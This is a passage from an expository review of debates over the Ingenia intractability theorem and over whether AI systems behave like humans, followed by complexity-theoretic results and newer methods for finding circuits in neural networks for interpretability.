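Guerzhoy also argues that anyone who believes humans are purely physical should be wary of such impossibility claims. His argument concerns P ≠ NP, the unproved statement that NP-hard problems are intractable. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If P ≠ NP implies that producing such organisms is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that we observe only because we would not exist otherwise. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable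 to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event, so he thinks sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may be begging the question.

His comparison with satisfiability suggests a way out of this dilemma. A problem can be intractable in general but still have easy instances. Evolution may have solved only an easy instance, in which case humans could exist without P = NP or extraordinary luck.

The argument also has limited force against the Ingenia theorem because the theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not have when it produced the first humans. At most, the argument shows that some physical process can produce human-level minds, which van Rooij and colleagues already accept as possible in principle.

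Children are a better comparison because they learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, from limited experience. But they start with an evolved brain, and they can ask questions and act on the world as well as watch. This suggests that human behaviour can be learned from the right starting point, but we still don't know how hard it is for engineers to find one. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues made a similar point about tractable minds, arguing that appeals to evolution only move the problem of intractability.

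### The 2026 restatement

As of December 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest restated the result that year in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* without mentioning his objection. They wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that companies "won't even be able to get close" if they keep spending astronomical resources on training.

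In 2026, van Rooij and Guest mainly wanted to warn psychologists. Some researchers hope to run experiments on AI systems instead of human participants, and van Rooij and Guest answer that these systems are decoys, which careful tests or even common-sense questions can expose. They also argue that a system can predict behaviour without explaining it. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem, so Guerzhoy's criticism doesn't affect it. Without separate evidence, though, the claim that every present system must be a decoy depends on the theorem.

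### High performance and human-like behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in the Ingenia theorem. Language models are a counterexample, at least for written language. Suppose the situation is the beginning of a sentence and the behaviour is the next word. If a person might plausibly continue with any of 500 words out of 50,000, a random guess is acceptable 1% of the time. If a program must beat chance by five percentage points, it passes by choosing an acceptable word 6% of the time, and today's language models choose one almost always.

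A system can meet this standard and still differ from people in important ways. The networks in Adolfi's speech study, for example, recognised most words in clear recordings but got no benefit from the silences that help people follow compressed speech. This is evidence that the networks process speech differently from people, but not that they fail to approximate human behaviour even slightly.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite a 2023 paper on severe testing by Jeffrey Bowers, Adolfi and others. Severe tests are valuable because a system can pass an easy test for reasons that have nothing to do with how people think. But if every success means the test was too easy, no result could count against the theorem. A fair test requires specifying in advance what would count as human-like performance.

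AI systems have improved quickly on tests of ability. In the ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2024, and an early version of its o3 model scored 75.7% that December. o3 scored about 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in the spring of 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored over 50% that December. These gains are hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's statement that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". They are weaker evidence about human-likeness, since a model can solve a puzzle in a way that no person would and make different mistakes from people.

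The Turing test measures something closer to human-likeness, because judges try to tell a person from a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular character, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. However, five minutes of conversation cover only a small part of human behaviour.

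The most direct evidence comes from Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on the results of psychology experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, covering subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. Centaur is close to a small-scale version of Dr. Ingenia's project, since its training data are pairs of situations and human responses. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that Centaur predicts behaviour with up to 64% accuracy.

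Centaur also handled some changes to the experiments. The New York Times (2025) describes a game in which the researchers replaced a spaceship with a flying carpet. People kept their strategy from the spaceship version, and so did Centaur. It also answered a kind of logic question that was not in its additional training. It tended to get right the questions that people got right and to fail on those they found hard. Similar mistakes are better evidence of human-likeness than a high score, because a system that was merely good at logic would not make them.

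Musslick (2025) tested whether Centaur could stand in for a human participant, and found that it predicts people's behaviour well but acts differently from them when it generates its own. This can happen because a model predicting a person's twentieth choice can use the nineteen choices the person really made, but when it plays the whole game it has to build on its own earlier choices. Small differences can then accumulate until its behaviour no longer resembles anybody's.

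A further study, published in *National Science Open* in January 2026 according to Live Science, also challenges the predictions. It argues that Centaur had learned patterns in the answers and was not responding to the meaning of the questions. If this is right, Centaur fits van Rooij and colleagues' description of a decoy, at least on the tasks tested. The cause could be the model, its training or the choice of experiments, and a different method might do better on the same data.

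## Can we find out how a trained network works?

Behavioural tests have not settled how Centaur makes its predictions, but researchers can also look inside a model. Inner interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Much of this work is circuit discovery, the search for a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Circuit discovery relies on the hypothesis that small circuits produce many of a network's abilities.

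AI safety researchers hope that knowing the circuits will help them predict what a model will do, find its vulnerabilities and edit out harmful or false information. Neuroscientists can't record from every neuron in a brain or switch neurons off at will, but they can do both in an artificial network. If the network performs a task in somewhat the same way as a brain, its circuits might suggest how the brain does it.

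### Lessons from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have been looking for the circuits behind behaviour for much longer than interpretability researchers have studied AI. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that interpretability researchers now face the same problems and can borrow some of the solutions.

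Many interpretability studies locate a neuron or layer that affects a behaviour but don't work out what it computes. In one study of a GPT model, editing the layers that carried a fact did not necessarily change it. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them much better once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation.

Vilas and colleagues also think researchers choose the scale of their explanations too arbitrarily. Some assumed that single neurons have meanings people can understand, until later work suggested that networks may spread a feature over many neurons. Others try to avoid theories altogether and work upwards from the smallest parts, but they still have to choose which parts to examine and which behaviours to test, and the assumptions behind those choices are harder to check when they are unstated. Some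 neuroscientists expected detailed maps of the brain's connections to reveal how it works, but critics say the mapping projects delivered less than they promised.

The proposed remedy is to explain an ability at four levels, building on work by the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. For the recall of facts, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. State the ability as a computational problem. The input is a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and the output is the missing item, "Paris".
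2. Propose an algorithm. The model might raise the scores of words associated with France, of words associated with capitals and of words associated with both, then add up the scores and choose the highest.
3. Identify the basic operations. Raising the scores could rely on a memory of paired "keys" and "values", in which a key detects a pattern in the input and its value supplies the associated information.
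4. Find the parts of the network that carry out these operations, such as particular layers.

A finding at one level can force a revision at another. For example, if the network's design cannot carry out the proposed algorithm, the researcher needs a different algorithm. Vilas and colleagues then recommend severe tests, which an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. Researchers can try their methods on a network whose workings they already know, to see whether the methods reject false explanations. They should also check whether an explanation holds for other kinds of facts, for the prompts that ordinary users write and for larger models.

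Vilas and colleagues offer this as a proposal about method and do not report experiments showing that it produces better explanations. They also consider careful selection of training data a more urgent way to make AI safer, and think the benefits of interpretability are more speculative for now.

### Full access does not make the search easy

A researcher who follows these steps still has to find the circuit. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) imagined removing the usual obstacles, such as incomplete maps of the network and limits on what researchers can observe or alter. They proved that finding a circuit sufficient to produce a given behaviour is still computationally hard, and so is finding an approximate one. But they modelled networks as general graphs, so the proofs did not apply directly to artificial neural networks.

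Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved similar results for multilayer perceptrons. These are simple neural networks made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The paper challenges the belief, which it calls folklore, that scientists can take a shortcut to theories of the mind by training networks and drawing insights from them, because every part of a network can be inspected.

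One of the proofs is a reduction from the problem of finding a group of people who all know each other. Suppose a host wants to know whether four of the guests all know each other. The reduction builds a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair neuron becomes active only if both people's neurons are active, and the network outputs 1 only if at least six pair neurons are active.

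The researcher then asks whether 12 of these neurons can produce the output 1 by themselves. They must include the input neuron, the output neuron and six pair neurons, which leaves four to represent people. Four people form six pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists exactly when the host's group does. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly, and finding them is NP-hard. The researcher can see every neuron and weight in this network but still has to find the right combination.

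### Circuits in a very small network

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), a spotlight paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, extended the analysis to many other questions about circuits. A very small network can illustrate the main ones. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and three neurons between the inputs and the output. Neuron A copies x, neuron B copies y, and neuron C adds x and y. The output is 1 if the total it receives from A, B and C is above zero, and 0 otherwise. So the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

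Every circuit keeps the inputs and the output, so a researcher only has to choose which of A, B and C to keep. A removed neuron sends nothing to the output.

| Circuit | Definition | For the input x = 1, y = 0 | For all four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Gives the network's answer by itself | Any set with A or C | Any set with C, or with both A and B |
| Minimal sufficient | Contains no smaller sufficient circuit | {A}, {C} | {C}, {A, B} |
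| Minimum sufficient | Has the fewest neurons of all sufficient circuits | {A}, {C} | {C} |
| Necessary (smallest examples) | Shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit | {A, C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |

A minimal circuit isn't always the smallest one. The circuit {A, B} is minimal because it fails if either neuron is removed, but C does the same job alone. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits informally as the neurons that all minimal circuits share. By that description, this network has no necessary circuit, since {C} and {A, B} share no neurons. Their theorems instead use the definition in the table.

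Neuron A by itself gives the right answer for three of the four inputs and fails only when x is 0 and y is 1. A researcher who had tested only the other three would wrongly conclude that A explains the network. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found a similar gap when removing inputs instead of neurons. A program that recognises digits from 16 image blocks needed only 11 of them to give the same answers on 510 test inputs, but 15 to do so on every possible input.

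### Which circuits are hard to find?

For larger networks, Adolfi and colleagues obtained these results:

| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation: find a few neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Clamping: find a few neurons that change the answer when fixed at a given value | NP-hard | NP-hard |
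| Patching: find a few neurons that make the network answer as it did to another input, when given their activity from that input | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: check that the answer survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

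In practice, coNP-hard means the same here as NP-hard, since most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems either.

A circuit that is sufficient for all inputs is probably harder to find than one that is sufficient for a single input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes one run of the circuit and one of the network. If each input consists of 100 values that can be 0 or 1, there are 2^100 inputs to check. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search for a circuit that works on all inputs belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder, so this method is not available for it.

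Finding a circuit stays hard even in shallow networks, because the network that represents the host's acquaintances always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, however many guests there are. Looking only for small circuits still leaves too many possibilities. A network of 10,000 neurons contains about 2.7 × 10^33 different sets of ten, and under a standard assumption, the search is not fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the circuit. The other hard tasks in the table also stay hard when many features like depth and circuit size are small. One exception is robustness for one input, which is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the chosen set.

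Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be within a few neurons of that size. Suppose a fast method always came within five neurons of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues combine six copies of a network into a larger one and apply the method to that. The result has at most five extra neurons, so the circuit in at least one copy has none and is the smallest possible. The method would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem quickly.

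They also show that no fast method can get as close to the minimum circuit size, in percentage terms, as the user likes. This doesn't rule out looser guarantees, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out fast methods that fail in only a small number of cases. But because the number of possible networks is exponential, a fast method could fail in more cases than that and still succeed on most networks.

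### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues therefore looked for easier questions whose answers would still be useful. A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit gives the same answer as the network and contains one known neuron, called the breaking point, whose removal changes that answer. Some of its other neurons may be unnecessary. In the small network, {B, C} is quasi-minimal for the input x = 1, y = 0 because removing C changes the answer, even though B is unnecessary.

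To find such a circuit, the algorithm puts the neurons in some order and uses the sequence of circuits left by removing them one at a time. With the order A, C, B, the sequence is {A, B, C}, {B, C}, {B} and the empty network. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one fails, so somewhere in the sequence a working circuit must come immediately before a failing one. The neuron removed between the two is the breaking point.

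The algorithm finds this place by binary search. It tests the circuit halfway along the sequence, continues in the second half if the circuit works and in the first half if it fails, and repeats until a working circuit and a failing one are next to each other. This works even if success and failure alternate along the sequence, because the part being searched always has a working circuit at one end and a failing one at the other. A network of a million neurons requires about 20 tests.

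A circuit found this quickly may be almost as large as the whole network. Removing the least important neurons first, judged by weights or gradients (measures of how strongly each neuron affects the output), may produce smaller circuits, but this isn't guaranteed. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a similar version of patching is tractable. It is also tractable to find "gnostic" neurons, which respond to every given example of a concept and to none of the given counterexamples.

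### What the theorems mean for trained networks

In practice, researchers mostly study trained transformers using heuristics, which often work but come with no guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues answer that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to any search for circuits among their neurons. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about the structure of interpretability problems, and say experiments suggest that real cases are at least as hard.

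The theorems show that, if the usual assumptions hold, no fast method can find the smallest circuits in every possible network. But that includes networks nobody trains, such as one that represents a host's acquaintances, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem also applies here, but it is weaker because an interpretability method has to work on many different networks.

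Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. One such structure would be redundancy, where many circuits can produce the same behaviour. A heuristic is then more likely to find one of them, but researchers are left with several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them. Adolfi and colleagues advise researchers to identify whatever structure exists and design methods around it, or to ask more modest questions.

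Adolfi and colleagues also offer an explanation for the mixed results of existing heuristics. A widely used method by Conmy and colleagues (2023) tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look convincing on test data even if they contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues did not test this explanation on trained networks.

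Other work has found such shortcomings. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes tests of how well six published circuits preserve a behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them and whether they are minimal. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in transformers met them to varying degrees. Niels and Iván showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass common tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality even though it contains a smaller circuit that also passes them.

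### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed methods that prove a circuit faithful throughout a continuous range of inputs. Researchers usually compare a circuit with its network on a sample of inputs, but a tiny change to one of those inputs can make their outputs differ. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves mathematical properties of neural networks, then checks that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout the range. The researchers remove a component from the circuit only if the circuit still passes this check without it.

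They tested it on image networks from research on verification. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. All the circuits found with the verifier were faithful throughout the ranges tested, compared with fewer than half of those found by sampling:

| Images | Faithful circuits, sampling | Average size, sampling / verifier | Average time, sampling / verifier |
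|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 seconds |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 seconds |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but took thousands of times longer to find. Hadad and colleagues also varied the activity of the neurons outside the circuit, which researchers normally fix at zero or at an average value. All of the verified circuits stayed faithful, compared with between 33% and 63% of those found in the usual ways.

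Removing components one at a time can still leave superfluous parts. Suppose a circuit contains one neuron that computes the answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing either of those two breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time removal produces a minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions that ensure this. A slower method calculates a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs the circuits matched that limit, so they were the smallest possible, even though finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in general.

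These guarantees cover small ranges around chosen images, not every possible input. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Searching large language models

For language models, researchers have concentrated on reducing the computation the search requires. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which infers the connections in a circuit statistically, whereas the leading methods intervene on the network and measure the effects. The computation CircuitLasso requires grows with the number of pairs of locations included, so ten times as many locations take about a hundred times as much computation. Whether it requires less than the leading intervention method therefore depends on how many locations the researcher wants to study. CircuitLasso runs in polynomial time, so by Adolfi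 and colleagues' theorems it can't be guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network.

Most methods also start from scratch for every new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error which connections to remove. After training on twelve behaviours, the program found faithful circuits for others without a new search. This suggests that methods can exploit regularities in the circuits of trained models, as Adolfi and colleagues recommend. But the program's reward depended on a circuit's faithfulness when researchers intervened on the model, which does not guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or that it works for every input.
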